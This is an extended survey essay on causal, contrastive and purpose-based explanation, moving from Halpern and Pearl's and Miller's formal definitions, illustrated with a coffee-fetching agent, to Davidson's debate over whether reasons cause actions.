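In the second part of *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2008) make an explanation depend on what the person asking already knows. In an example they borrow from Peter Gärdenfors, someone asks why Mr. Johansson has lung cancer. It may help to hear that he worked for years in asbestos manufacturing. But someone who already knows about his job needs to hear about the connection between asbestos and cancer.

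They represent an asker's knowledge as a list of the contexts she thinks possible. A fact explains an outcome to her if:

1. the outcome happens in every context on her list, so she accepts that it happened;
2. the fact is a cause of the outcome in every context on her list where the fact is true (for this purpose a cause may have superfluous parts);
3. no part of the fact would be enough by itself; and
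4. the fact is true in some contexts on her list and false in others, so she doesn't know it yet.

Suppose a visitor sees the agent with its kitchen coffee. She knows the equations of the larger model but hasn't seen the desk, so she doesn't know whether the agent's own card, a colleague's card, or both were there. "Its own card was there" explains the coffee to her, because the agent uses that card whenever it can. "A colleague's card was there" doesn't fully explain it, because the agent's own card may have been there too, in which case the colleague's card wasn't a cause. Halpern and Pearl call this second answer a *partial explanation*, and grade it by the probability that it is a cause, given that it is true. If the visitor thinks the agent's own card is missing on one in ten of the mornings when a colleague's card is there, the grade is 0.1.

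On Halpern and Pearl's view, an explanation must tell the asker something he didn't already know. Someone who saw both cards on the desk has nothing left to learn, so for him the coffee has no explanation. Halpern and Pearl accept this consequence, though it sounds strange.

### From a cause to a pair of values

Miller (2021), in *Contrastive explanation*, extends these definitions to questions with a foil. He defines a *contrastive cause* as a pair of values for the same variable or group of variables. The first value is at least part of a cause of the fact, and the second would be at least part of a cause of the foil in some hypothetical situation that the model allows. The foil must be false, and the pair should cover as many variables as possible. The two values must also differ, which is Miller's version of Lipton's difference condition.

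One of Miller's examples is a program that classifies pictures of arthropods. A picture shows six legs, five eyes, a stinger and four wings, and the program answers "bee". All these features are causes of the answer. But if someone asks why it answered "bee" rather than "fly", the legs and eyes are not part of the explanation, because in Miller's table a fly has the same number of each. The explanation is that the picture shows a stinger and four wings, while a fly has no stinger and only two wings.

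In the larger model, the pair (Own = 1, Own = 0) explains why the coffee agent used its own card rather than a colleague's. Its own card was there, and without it the agent would have borrowed a colleague's. The colleague's card isn't part of the explanation because it has to be on the desk for the foil too. The explanation from Winikoff's program also included the agent's preference for its own card. That preference can't appear here because it is built into the equation for *UsesColleague*. If we make it a variable, it appears as a second pair.

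Lipton's condition would keep only the preference. Miller compares two values of one variable, which avoids having to decide which events correspond, but the card then qualifies too. Others have also had to adapt Lipton's condition. *Rethinking Explanations* (2026) reports that the condition, taken literally, gives no promising definition in description logics, which are formal languages for stating facts about categories and their members. In *Why this and not that?*, Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025) compute causes for both P and Q and compare them directly.

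### Another outcome, or another day

Like Gijsbers, Miller separates questions about a single choice ("why this card rather than that one?") from questions that compare two occasions ("why the kitchen today but the shop yesterday?"). *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller 2018), an earlier version of the paper, calls these "alternative" and "congruent" questions, while the published version calls them "counterfactual" and "bi-factual". The older names are less confusing, since neither kind is a counterfactual question in the usual sense.

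Congruent questions are easier to answer because we don't have to invent a situation in which the foil happens. Suppose neither card was on the desk yesterday. We compare the causes of the agent going to the kitchen today with the causes of it not going yesterday, and report that its own card was on the desk today but not yesterday. The colleague's card was also there only today, but we leave it out because it was not a cause of today's trip.

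The equations may also differ between the two situations. If someone updated the agent's program overnight, the right answer may be a changed equation rather than a changed variable. One can also ask a congruent question, such as why the agent did the same thing on both days although something had changed. Miller thinks researchers have neglected congruent questions, and he cites a study in which some intensive-care clinicians wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms but not necessarily the same diagnosis.

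### A planner chooses between the shop and the kitchen

Miller also works through an example with a planner, a program that chooses actions to reach its goals. His version uses only letters, but the coffee story fits them:

| Action | Needs | Brings about |
|---|---|---|
| A1: go to the shop | P1: money | G1: good coffee; G3: any coffee at all |
| A2: use the kitchen machine | P2: a card in hand | G2: free coffee; G3: any coffee at all |
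| A3: pick up a card | nothing | P2: a card in hand |

In the causal model, a P variable is true if the agent has what the action needs, a G variable is true if the agent has that goal, and an A variable is true if the agent chooses that action. The equations are

A1 = P1 and (G1 or G3)

A2 = P2 and (G2 or G3),

and the agent chooses A3 when it needs P2 to be true and it isn't.

Suppose the agent has money and a card in hand. It wants good coffee, and has neither free coffee nor "any coffee at all" as a goal. So P1, P2 and G1 are true, while G2 and G3 are false. A1 is then true, because P1 and G1 are. A2 is false, because the agent has neither of the goals that the kitchen would serve. The agent goes to the shop. (Miller's text makes G3 true as well, but then his equations would send the agent to both places.)

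Why did it go to the shop rather than the kitchen? We need changes that would make A2 true and A1 false. Making G2 true sends the agent to the kitchen, but it still goes to the shop too. Making G1 false as well cancels the shop. P2 stays as it is, since the agent needs a card in hand to use the machine. Miller's contrastive cause is therefore the pair

(G1 and not G2, not G1 and G2).

The agent wanted good coffee and not free coffee, and to get the foil we would have to swap the two goals.

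Taking away the agent's money and making free coffee a goal would also produce the foil, though Miller doesn't list this option. It too changes only two variables, so it is hard to see why the definition should exclude it. The omission wouldn't matter much to someone who knows the equations, because she can infer that the agent has money from seeing it choose the shop.

The contrastive *explanation* includes only the part of the answer that the asker doesn't know. Someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals gets both halves, while someone who already knows that it wanted good coffee, as Miller's asker does, gets only "it wasn't after free coffee". If she also knows that it had a card in hand, she needs no explanation, because she can work out that it would have used the kitchen machine if it had wanted free coffee.

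The one-item answer is weaker than Miller suggests, because the asker in his example doesn't know whether the agent had a card. If the agent had no card, it couldn't have used the machine whatever its goals were, so its lack of interest in free coffee would not have been a cause. The answer is therefore only a partial explanation under Halpern and Pearl's second condition, and how good it is depends on how likely the asker thinks it is that the agent had a card.

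In another case, the agent wants free coffee but has no card in hand, so it picks one up. Why did it do that rather than use the machine? Someone who knows its goals and all the equations can infer that it had no card, so again she needs no explanation. But the visitor who has never seen a coffee machine with a card reader doesn't know that A2 depends on P2, which is part of an equation. Miller's more general definition allows an explanation to include this, so she can be told that the machine won't run without a card. She would get the same answer if she asked what the card was for.

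### The modeller's choice of variables

The colleague's card was half of a cause in the three-variable model and no cause at all in the larger one, although both models describe the same morning. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, what counts as a cause always depends on the model. Only variables inside the model can be causes, not anything the modeller leaves in the context. In their example of two arsonists who burn down a forest, the arsonists' motives belong to the context, so the wish to start the fire can't be a cause of it, although the dropped matches can.

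Halpern and Pearl call this "a feature of our model, not a bug". People who argue about causes, in court for example, are often arguing about which description of the events is right, and with a formal model they have to do so openly. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (Halpern 2014) defends this view with five examples that critics had used against the definition. In each, two quite different stories fit the critics' sparse model. Once Halpern models the story in more detail, usually by adding variables for how the cause worked, the definition gives the expected result.

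A critic can reply that it is easy to add variables until the model gives the verdict one already believes. Halpern shows that this is a real danger, since adding variables can make an event alternate endlessly between being a cause and not being one. If he considers only alternatives at least as normal as what actually happened, a new variable may turn a cause into a non-cause, but never the reverse. Someone still has to decide what is normal, because the equations don't determine it. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, had already concluded that causality must involve more than the equations. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) concedes that choosing variables and defaults needs far more work before people can use causal models in applications.

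Halpern and Pearl give an example of how a modeller can create an explanation just by naming something. A television has sound but no picture. The only cause its owner knows of is a broken picture tube, but sometimes the picture disappears for no reason she can identify. If the unknown reason stays in the context, the blank screen may have no explanation. If the modeller represents it with a variable, that variable can be the explanation, even though nobody has learned anything about televisions. Halpern and Pearl compare this to explaining events by gods, or symptoms by the name of a syndrome.

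The choice of variables matters even more when the agent is a neural network. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, explain the crashes of a simulated self-driving car, considering only the obstacles on the track as possible causes. One crash can be reproduced with only obstacles 3, 5 and 6, or with only obstacles 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 alone doesn't change the outcome, but removing 1 and 3 together does. This explanation is useful to an engineer who can rerun the simulator but can't look inside the network. It doesn't show whether the network had learned something wrong, because the causal model has no variable for that.

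Including every variable isn't practical either, because an exact test has to search through the sets of variables that might be held fixed, and each added variable doubles the number of sets. Urbaniak and colleagues sample the sets instead, which makes larger models manageable but can miss a rare set that would have revealed a cause. For an agent that learned its behaviour, someone must first build or learn the causal model, as researchers have done for some game-playing agents.

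### Goals among the causes

In Miller's planner, "it wanted good coffee" and "it had money" are both variables that the choice of A1 depends on. Miller notes that this makes the causal graph look inverted, because going to the shop brings about good coffee, but the arrow runs from G1 to A1.

A defender can say that the arrow points the right way. The good coffee is still in the future when the agent sets off, so it can't move the agent, but having the goal can. We can also test the claim by setting G1 to false and seeing whether the agent still goes to the shop. The same method then works for goals, money and cards, so we don't need a separate theory of purposes.

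The critic objects that nothing in the causal model identifies good coffee as the purpose of the trip. Suppose the programmer had written a rule that sends the agent to the shop on Tuesdays if it has money. If we replace G1 with a variable for "it is Tuesday", the equation for A1 keeps its form, and the method gives "because it was Tuesday" just as it gave "because it wanted good coffee". Both could be causes, but only good coffee is something the agent is trying to get. The planner's table of actions includes the fact that going to the shop gets good coffee, but the causal model keeps only the rule that the agent chooses the shop when it has that goal. A formal definition of intention, built on the same kind of model, is meant to fill this gap.

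Beliefs raise a similar difficulty. A modeller can include one variable for whether Ann is out and another for whether the agent's program records her as out, but nothing in the equations makes the second a belief about the first. Halpern and Pass point out that the standard definition can't handle claims such as "if we made Alice believe that the vaccine was effective, she would take it". They restate it so that it works with any theory of counterfactuals, including theories that cover beliefs. Their version can also allow us to reason backwards from an action to the agent's goals. Most people asked to imagine the agent in the kitchen would probably suppose that it wanted free coffee, but setting A2 to true in an ordinary causal model changes nothing about the agent's goals.

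A contrast can also remove the goal from the answer. In another of Miller's cases, the agent wants coffee of any kind on both Monday and Tuesday. On Monday it has money but no card and goes to the shop, and on Tuesday it has a card but no money and goes to the kitchen. The explanation cites the money and the card. It leaves out the goal, even if the asker doesn't know it, because the goal was the same on both days. The defender can say that this is what the asker requested, and that she can ask a plain "why?" as well. But if she doesn't, she won't find out that the agent went to either place for coffee.

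## Whether an agent's reasons are causes of its action

Miller's planner treats the wish for good coffee as a cause of the trip to the shop, just like having money. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether people's reasons cause their actions in the same way. Donald Davidson argued that they do in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *reasons and causes*, the orthodox view at the time was that they don't, but Davidson's position has since become the standard one. The essay is now the first chapter of his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001).

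Many of Davidson's opponents drew on Wittgenstein, and several had written for a series of small red books on the philosophy of psychology. In *One Fell Swoop*, Sandis (2015) argues that Davidson lumped together writers who disagreed about much. But they shared a suspicion that models from natural science, such as physical mechanisms, cannot explain why people act.

### Three things called a reason

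The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), which its authors revised in 2024, distinguishes three things that people call a reason:

- A *normative reason* is a fact that counts in favour of an action.
- A *motivating reason* is a consideration in the light of which the agent acts. It may be false, or a bad reason.
- An *explanatory reason* is a fact that explains why the agent acted.

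A single fact can favour an action, move the agent to do it, and explain why the agent did it. But different things can play these roles, as in Shakespeare's *Othello*, where Iago convinces Othello that his wife Desdemona has been unfaithful, and Othello kills her. Nothing favours the killing, since she has been faithful, and infidelity would hardly favour murder anyway. Her supposed infidelity moves Othello to kill her, though it never happened. The fact that he *believes* she has been unfaithful explains the killing.

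The same thing can happen to the coffee agent. Suppose it ranks Ann's coffee first and still records her as out, although she came back ten minutes ago. When it heads for the kitchen, it acts on the consideration that Ann is out, but that consideration is false and so favours no action. The fact that its program records her as out explains why it goes.

Philosophers disagree about what sort of thing a motivating reason is. Davidson took it to be a pair of mental states. Most now take it to be *what* the agent believes, because Othello's deliberations are about Desdemona, not his own beliefs. We can leave this open and ask whether *having* the reason causes the action.

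An agent can also have a reason and not act on it. In the encyclopedia's example, someone has two reasons to hoover early in the morning: there won't be time later, and the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. She might act on both, or only on the first. The reason she acts on is her *operative reason*. Sandis quotes the philosopher Jonathan Dancy's point that we can always go on to ask how the agent came to be someone whom such considerations influence.

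### Anscombe's "Why?"

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe picked out intentional actions using a special sense of the question "Why?", which asks for the agent's own reason for acting. If someone knocks a cup off a table and says, "I thought I saw a face at the window and it made me jump", he has told us the cause but not a reason, because he didn't do it for a reason.

People can also reject the question by saying that they didn't know they were doing it. Davidson's example is a man who comes home and flips a switch, which turns on the light, illuminates the room and alerts a prowler. On Davidson's view, the man has done one thing, which we can describe in four ways. He can say that he flipped the switch because he wanted to turn on the light, but if we ask why he alerted the prowler, he can only say that he didn't know there was one. So an action has a reason only under some descriptions.

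An agent who says he acted "for no particular reason" is still answering the question of why he acted. Davidson takes him to mean that he had no reason beyond wanting to do what he did.

### A want and a belief

Davidson holds that an agent who acts for a reason has a *primary reason*, and that this reason causes the action. A primary reason consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that this action, under the description in question, is of that kind.

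The favourable attitude, which Davidson calls a "pro attitude", can be a desire, a moral principle, a social convention or a passing fancy. An agent can have such an attitude without judging that the action is worth doing. A man may have a lifelong urge to drink a can of paint without ever thinking, even as he gives in to it, that it would be worthwhile.

When we explain an action, we rarely mention both the attitude and the belief. If the coffee agent says it picked up its card because the kitchen machine needs one, we can infer that it wants kitchen coffee. Other explanations also imply a primary reason without stating it. If we say someone poisoned a rival out of jealousy, we imply that he presumably wanted to harm the rival and believed the poison would do so.

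Later philosophers, and eventually Davidson himself, gave intentions a larger role. I may spend years wanting clean teeth and believing that a dentist could clean them before I intend to go to one. But Davidson and his opponents disagree mainly about the second part of his account, which concerns causation.

### Two reasons to go to Chicago

Amelie has two reasons to go to Chicago: she could meet Carol there, and she could meet Steve. She goes, but only to meet Carol. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, uses her to set out Davidson's argument, which runs roughly as follows:

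1. An agent can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without performing it for that reason.
2. So when we say that Amelie went *because* she wanted to meet Carol, the "because" must express something that is true of that wish and not of her wish to meet Steve.
3. It can't be that the wish to meet Carol makes the trip reasonable, since the wish to meet Steve does that too.
4. The best account of the difference is that the wish to meet Carol caused the trip, and the wish to meet Steve didn't.

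Davidson's opponents had said that a reason explains an action by placing it in a wider pattern. In an example from A. I. Melden, a driver raises his arm, and we understand why once we know he is signalling a turn. Davidson agrees that this redescription explains the action, but only if we already assume that the driver raised his arm in order to signal. A driver could be approaching a turn, know that he ought to signal and how to do it, and yet raise his arm to wave to a friend.

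Davidson's argument depends on there being no better account of the "because", as Speaks (2004) points out in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, so it isn't a proof. Dickenson (2007), in *Reasons, Causes, and Contrasts*, reads it as an argument to the best *contrastive* explanation. An earlier dissertation, *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* (2004), concludes that the argument is more complicated than philosophers usually suppose, and that it fails.

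Capraru separates three claims that the argument might support. The first is that the reasons we act on cause our actions. The second is that causing the action is what *makes* something the reason we acted on. The third is that causation is part of our ordinary concept of acting for a reason. Someone could accept the first claim without the second. They could agree that Amelie's wish to meet Carol caused her trip and still think that something else, perhaps her intention, made it her reason for going.

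### Are reasons too closely tied to actions to cause them?

Melden's main objection was that reasons and actions are logically connected. A driver doesn't count as intentionally signalling a turn unless he means to signal. But according to Hume, cause and effect are logically independent, so the driver's intention can't cause his signalling.

Davidson replies that logical connections hold between *descriptions* of events. Nothing counts as sunburn unless the sun caused it, but the sun's rays and the burn are still two separate things. We can describe any cause in a way that guarantees the connection. If A caused B, we can describe A as "the cause of B", and "the cause of B caused B" is true by logic alone, but A still caused B.

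A critic might say that wanting something just means being disposed to do whatever one thinks will get it, so "she wanted to" explains an action about as well as "it's soluble" explains why sugar dissolved. Davidson replies that even the solubility explanation gives some information, because putting a thing in water could make it dissolve in some other way. He also denies that wants are like solubility, which we define by a single test, because people also show a want in their feelings and in actions it gives them no reason for.

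Another objection, from H. L. A. Hart and A. M. Honoré, is that if one thing causes another, there must be a general law behind it. But when we say that someone handed over the money because a robber threatened him, we don't imply that he would do so again in the same circumstances. Davidson replies that we can know a cause without knowing the law. He is certain that a rock broke the window, because he saw it happen, but he couldn't say which blows will break which windows. There may well be a law, but it needn't mention rocks and windows, or threats and money. It might be a law of physics or neurology.

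I think these replies show that reasons *can* be causes. They do not support the further claim that causing an action is what makes something the agent's reason for it.

### The climber who lets go

Davidson provided the best-known counterexample to that claim. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. This thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His want and belief caused the movement and gave him a reason to let go, but he didn't let go intentionally.

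Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*. The deviation can also occur after the agent has acted. In another of Davidson's examples, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The man fired intentionally, but it would be odd to say that he killed his enemy intentionally.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* describes several attempts to rule such cases out. One requires that the killing follow the agent's plan, and the plan didn't include the pigs. For the climber, many philosophers require that the want guide the movement as it happens, not just start it. If the rope had been stickier, a climber who meant to let go would have opened his hand differently, but the unnerved climber would not have adjusted.

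The same test applies to a robot version of the coffee agent. Suppose that loading the goal of getting coffee overloads the robot's power supply, which makes its gripper snap shut, by chance on the card. Deleting the goal would have prevented this, so the goal was a cause. But if the card had been a few inches to the left, the gripper would have closed on nothing, whereas a robot picking up its card would have moved its arm to reach it. A log that recorded the goal as leading to the grip would be accurate, but it would be wrong to say that the robot took the card in order to get coffee.

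Davidson doubted that anyone could fully specify the right kind of causation. In a footnote to his 1963 essay, he hoped for a complete set of conditions for intentional action, but he later gave up that hope. So in his view, a reason must cause an action to be one we acted on, but causing it is not enough. Speaks asks whether this leaves Davidson's "because" as unexplained as his opponents'. It does leave part of it unexplained, since Amelie's wish to meet Carol is her reason for the trip only if it caused the trip *in the right way*. But Davidson can still say that a wish that had no influence on her trip was not her reason for making it.

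### "In order to meet Carol"

George Wilson and Scott Sehon think there is a simpler way to distinguish Amelie's two reasons. She went *in order to* meet Carol, and she didn't go in order to meet Steve. They think that giving her reason means identifying the purpose of her trip, and they deny that we can reduce purposes to causes. According to *Wilson's teleological alternative to causalism*, Davidson holds that having the reason was a cause of the agent's bodily movements, and non-causalists deny this. Carl Ginet offers a related answer for free actions. Amelie's intention to meet Carol by going to Chicago accompanies her trip and determines her reason for it, whether or not the intention causes the trip.

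A causalist will ask what makes it true that an agent acted for one purpose and not another. Some anti-causalists answer with counterfactuals. In an example from Guido Löhrer and Sehon, Mary eats asparagus, which is both healthy and delicious. If she would have eaten it even if it weren't delicious, but not if it weren't healthy, then she ate it for her health. Löhrer and Sehon hold that these counterfactuals are true because of the purpose of her action, not because of what caused it.

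This test can give the wrong result when the agent has a backup reason. Megan Fritts, who also distinguishes reasons by counterfactuals, imagines that she goes to an egg stand because she has a crush on the farmer. She is also planning to make omelettes, so she would have gone for the eggs even if the farmer had been away. The test therefore implies that the farmer wasn't her reason.

Fritts replies that if the omelettes really didn't move her, removing the farmer wouldn't be enough to send her to the stand. The omelettes would also have to start to move her. That may be true of some people, but it is easy to write a program that turns to its second goal whenever the first is missing. Removing the first goal is then the only change needed.

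Capraru thinks anti-causalists have answered Davidson's original challenge but face a harder one. People often do what they have reason to do, so we can use their reasons to predict their actions much better than chance. This "looks like a staggering coincidence" unless reasons cause actions.

Wilson treats it as a fundamental fact about agency that people don't try to do things unless they have some objective. Capraru finds this hard to believe of human beings, whose rationality comes and goes for ordinary reasons. He imagines that after a bad night he eats a whole meringue pie he had meant to share with his dinner guests, and that he behaves sensibly the next day because he has slept. Sehon replies instead that each purposeful action has some causal story, but that these stories have nothing in common that physical scientists could recognise. Capraru answers that cognitive scientists might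 find what they have in common even if physicists can't.

Anti-causalists could also say that intentions cause actions, and that people form their intentions "in the light of" their reasons. But then they have to explain what "in the light of" means. If it means that the reasons cause the intentions, they have conceded the point.

On a more radical view, the reason for an action is whichever reason makes the most sense of it. Capraru objects that this makes us out to be far more rational than we are. Someone who puts off writing a report may have an excellent reason to rest and a silly reason to reorganise her bookshelf, and the silly one may have moved her.

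I think Capraru's challenge gives us good grounds to believe that reasons generally cause actions. Purposes might still explain actions in their own right, but it would be strange if having a purpose made no difference to what anyone did.

### Two sufficient reasons

Almost everyone in this debate assumes that Amelie could have two good enough reasons to go but act on only one. In a similar case in the Stanford entry on action, Larry goes to Gus the Barber for a haircut. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes Gus has one, but the entry stipulates that he didn't go for the soda. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* attributes to Davidson the stronger claim that we have many reasons for acting as we did, but only one of them is the reason we acted that way.

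George Botterill, one of Lavelle's co-authors on absences, questions this assumption in "Right and Wrong Reasons in Folk-Psychological Explanation". He came to the subject through the theory of causation. According to the University of Sheffield's *Dr George Botterill*, he has been trying to develop a realist account of causation by applying a contrastive model of causal explanation.

Botterill agrees with Dickenson that Davidson was making an inference to the best explanation. But Davidson wanted to explain the existence of cases in which an agent has more than one reason and acts because of only one of them. If there are no such cases, there is nothing for causation to explain. Everyday psychology seems to allow them, but Botterill argues that they become doubtful once we recognise that giving someone's reason is a form of contrastive explanation.

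Amelie's trip to Chicago shows how the doubt arises. Her wish to meet Carol and her wish to meet Steve both favoured going over staying at home. We can assume that either wish alone would have been enough to get her there, and that with neither she would have stayed at home. So when we ask why she went rather than staying at home, the contrast gives us no basis for citing her wish to meet Carol over her wish to meet Steve.

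Davidson could insist that only the wish to meet Carol caused her trip. But he introduced causation to explain a difference we were supposed to have noticed already. If our only ground for saying that she went for Carol and not for Steve is that one wish caused the trip and the other didn't, we can't use that difference as evidence for the causal theory.

Other foils do separate her reasons. Suppose Steve lives in Chicago and Carol is there only for the weekend. Then Amelie's wish to see Carol explains why she went this weekend rather than next. If she took a hotel near Steve's flat, her wish to see Steve explains why she stayed there rather than downtown. "I went because of Carol, not because of Steve" is a good answer to someone who asks why she went this weekend, but it doesn't imply that her wish to see Steve played no part in her going to Chicago.

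Asarnow (2021), in *Action and Rationalization*, gives a case with the same structure. Someone walks to the library to borrow a book, and keeps to the sunny side of the street to avoid ice. Both desires helped to cause the same walk, but avoiding ice wasn't her reason for going to the library. Asarnow concludes that we can't tell from causation alone which reason goes with which description of an action. A reason must also make sense of the action under that description. This explains how we can truthfully give one reason and leave out another when both helped to cause the action.

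Still, people say things like "I did it for this reason, not for that one", and often mean it. Botterill accepts that such remarks can be sincere, but he takes them to be reports of conscious reasoning, and holds that even then they are not authoritative about the mechanism that moved the person. Amelie may remember thinking only about Carol when she bought her ticket. Her memory is good evidence of what she was thinking about, but her wish to see Steve may also have helped cause her to buy it.

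Davidson accepts part of this. He imagines someone who poisons Charles and has two motives, to save Charles pain and to get him out of the way. Davidson says the poisoner may be wrong "about which motive made you do it". But he can be wrong about *which* motive did only if just one of them did. Given Botterill's objection, another possibility is that both did, and that the poisoner's mistake was to think he had to choose between them. Davidson also says that we usually know our reasons without evidence, and Speaks complains that he doesn't explain how anyone could know a *cause* in that way.

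I think the best defence of Davidson is that we can build an agent of the kind he describes. The coffee agent could have a second goal, returning a mug to the kitchen. One version of its program takes the first goal on a list, finds a plan for it and carries out the plan. Coffee is first, so the agent goes to the kitchen. The second goal would also have been enough to send it there, but this morning the program never read that goal. The agent therefore had two sufficient reasons and acted on one, just as it had two cards on the desk and used one.

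Another version of the program gives a trip two points for each goal it would serve, and sends the agent if the total is at least two. The trip to the kitchen scores four. Both goals counted towards it and either would have been enough, so there is no fact about which one the agent "really" went for. If the programmer has added a line that prints the first goal on the list as the reason, this agent will report that it went for coffee, just as the first version did, but its report will be misleading.

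So Botterill's objection doesn't apply to every possible agent. Whether it applies to people depends on whether their motives work more like the list or more like the points, and they can't settle this just by consulting their memories. (For language models, researchers have begun to test by experiment which reason moved the model.)

If the objection applies to people, Davidson's argument loses its best cases. When one reason is too weak to have moved the agent alone, as Larry's wish for cream soda may have been, the asparagus test already distinguishes it from the stronger one, and anti-causalists can use that test too. The test fails only when both reasons are sufficient, and Botterill doubts those cases. Capraru's argument would survive, because it starts from the fact that people generally do what they have reason to do, and it doesn't need anyone to have acted on just one of two sufficient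 reasons. But it wouldn't help Steve find out whether he was part of the reason for Amelie's visit. She could sincerely but mistakenly tell him that she came only to see Carol.

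## Explaining an action by its purpose

A *purpose explanation* explains an action by what it was for, which is usually something later than the action. Philosophers call such explanations teleological, and some AI papers call them telic. If Steve had asked Amelie what she came to Chicago *for*, she would have named a meeting that hadn't happened yet when she bought her ticket. Similarly, in "It went to the kitchen to get coffee", the coffee comes after the walk. If the coffee machine has broken down, the coffee never comes, yet the explanation is just as good. It is puzzling how something in the future, or something that never happens, could explain a walk that is already over.

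Many scientists have thought that a purpose couldn't explain an action. According to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, people who consider themselves hard-nosed still use the word "teleology" to dismiss an argument. The philosopher Ernest Nagel thought they did this because they take the word to mean that future events are "active agents in their own realization". Philosophers have found at least three ways to say that an agent walks down the corridor to get coffee without implying that the future coffee causes the walk.

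### Where the purpose comes from

The simplest account, which worked for Miller's planner, is that the agent already has the goal when it sets off, and the goal causes it to act, as a person's wish does on Davidson's view. *Active Inference* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent. It stores beliefs about its current state separately from its preferences, which take the form of higher probabilities for some observations than for others. In a maze where it may find cheese or get a shock, it can represent both that it has no cheese and that it prefers cheese. It then chooses actions that it expects to bring it closer to what it prefers, and an observer can inspect each step.

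Larry Wright looked to the past instead. Trusted (1987), in *Teleological Explanations*, quotes his formula. An agent S does B for the sake of G if and only if

1. B tends to bring about G, and
2. B occurs *because* it tends to bring about G.

Walking to the kitchen also tends to wear out the carpet, but that isn't why the agent does it. Wright's formula doesn't require the agent to represent coffee. A programmer may have tried several routines and kept this one because it produced coffee.

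Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) describes several strategies for predicting what a thing will do. We can take the *physical stance* and work out its behaviour from its construction and the laws of physics. We can take the *design stance* and assume that it will do what its designer built it to do, which is how we know when an alarm clock will ring. Or we can take the *intentional stance* and treat it as a rational agent. We then work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants, given those beliefs. Dennett holds that if this last strategy works reliably for a great deal of the thing's behaviour, the thing really has beliefs and desires.

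*The intentional stance* raises an objection to this. Suppose Martian physicists could predict the closing Dow Jones by tracking every particle on Wall Street, without ever assuming that a broker wants anything. It may then seem that brokers have wants only from the point of view of observers like us. Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing a real pattern, because a broker can place the same order by phone, by keyboard or by shouting, and these have little in common as movements of particles.

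### A thermostat, an empty machine and a trained program

Dennett is willing to say that a thermostat turns off the boiler when it "comes to believe" that the room is warm enough. The other two accounts don't clearly rule this out, though many people find it absurd. The dial stores a temperature, which might count as representing it. The thermostat also closes its switch because doing so tends to warm the room, since otherwise nobody would have installed it.

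The philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes excluding it with a *unity condition* (*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, 1993), which lets us explain behaviour by a goal only if the goal unites episodes that otherwise have little in common. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. That rule covers everything it does, so we learn nothing more by saying that it wants food. But another animal may hunt in many ways, in response to many different signs. The goal of getting food unites these episodes, because in each one the animal can do something to get food and makes movements that tend to get it. We can then predict that "it will go after that rabbit somehow", without knowing how.

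The thermostat does not meet this condition because a single rule connects its temperature reading to its switch. The coffee agent meets it, but only modestly, because it may take a card, spend money or visit Ann, depending on what is available.

If the kitchen machine is out of beans, the stored goal still explains the trip. So does Wright's formula, because such trips *tend* to produce coffee even if this one doesn't. But Nissen (1983) objects that Wright can't account for some behaviour directed at impossible goals. If someone sends the agent to a coffee shop on the fifth floor of a four-storey building, nothing it does tends to get it there. Yet we know what it is looking for, and can predict from this that it will climb the stairs.

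Bennett explains ordinary failures by comparing them with successes. An animal that snaps at a piece of bark may be trying to catch a fly, because the bark looks like the flies it usually catches and the same snap would have caught one. Likewise, the agent at the empty machine is doing what would have got it coffee in a similar kitchen. This doesn't explain the fifth-floor case, because there is no success to compare it with.

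With agents that learn, the accounts can disagree about an action's purpose. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) discusses a program trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin while avoiding enemies. The player starts at the left of each level, and the coin is normally at the far right. When researchers moved the coin after training, the program ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

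Behaviour shaped by rewards seems to suit Wright's account, and Ringen (1985) argues that some of it counts as goal-directed on that account. On the original levels, running right tends to get the coin, and the program runs right because this got the coin in training. So by Wright's formula, it runs right for the sake of the coin. But once the coin moves, the program no longer goes for it, and we can still predict its behaviour well by assuming that it is trying to reach the end of the level. We can't tell just from watching whether the program represents either goal.

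An explanation of how the program came to run to the right should mention the coin. But telling someone who is about to move the coin that the program is trying to reach it would mislead them.

### The two bombers

An action also has effects that are not part of its purpose. When the coffee agent goes to the kitchen, it gets coffee, it holds a card, and the machine makes a noise that disturbs the person next door. Getting coffee is the goal, and holding the card is a means to it. The noise is a side effect, even if the agent knew it would happen.

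The philosopher Michael Bratman illustrated the difference between intending an outcome and expecting it with two bombers who both want to help win a war. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school and kill the children in it, so that the terrified population will give up. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions factory. He knows the bombing will also kill the children in the school next door, and he has worried about this, but he has decided that destroying the factory is worth it. Both men expect to kill the children, but only Terror Bomber intends to, because his plan depends on their deaths.

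Bratman argues that the two men differ in how the deaths figure in their planning. Terror Bomber has to work out how to bring them about, for instance by finding out when the children are in class. He also has to reject plans that would interfere, such as moving troops if that would lead the enemy to evacuate the school. If the children go elsewhere, he has to change his target. Strategic Bomber can move the troops, and if the school turns out to be empty, he will bomb the factory anyway. Similarly, the coffee agent will look for another card if its own is missing, but it won't look for someone to disturb if the room next door is empty.

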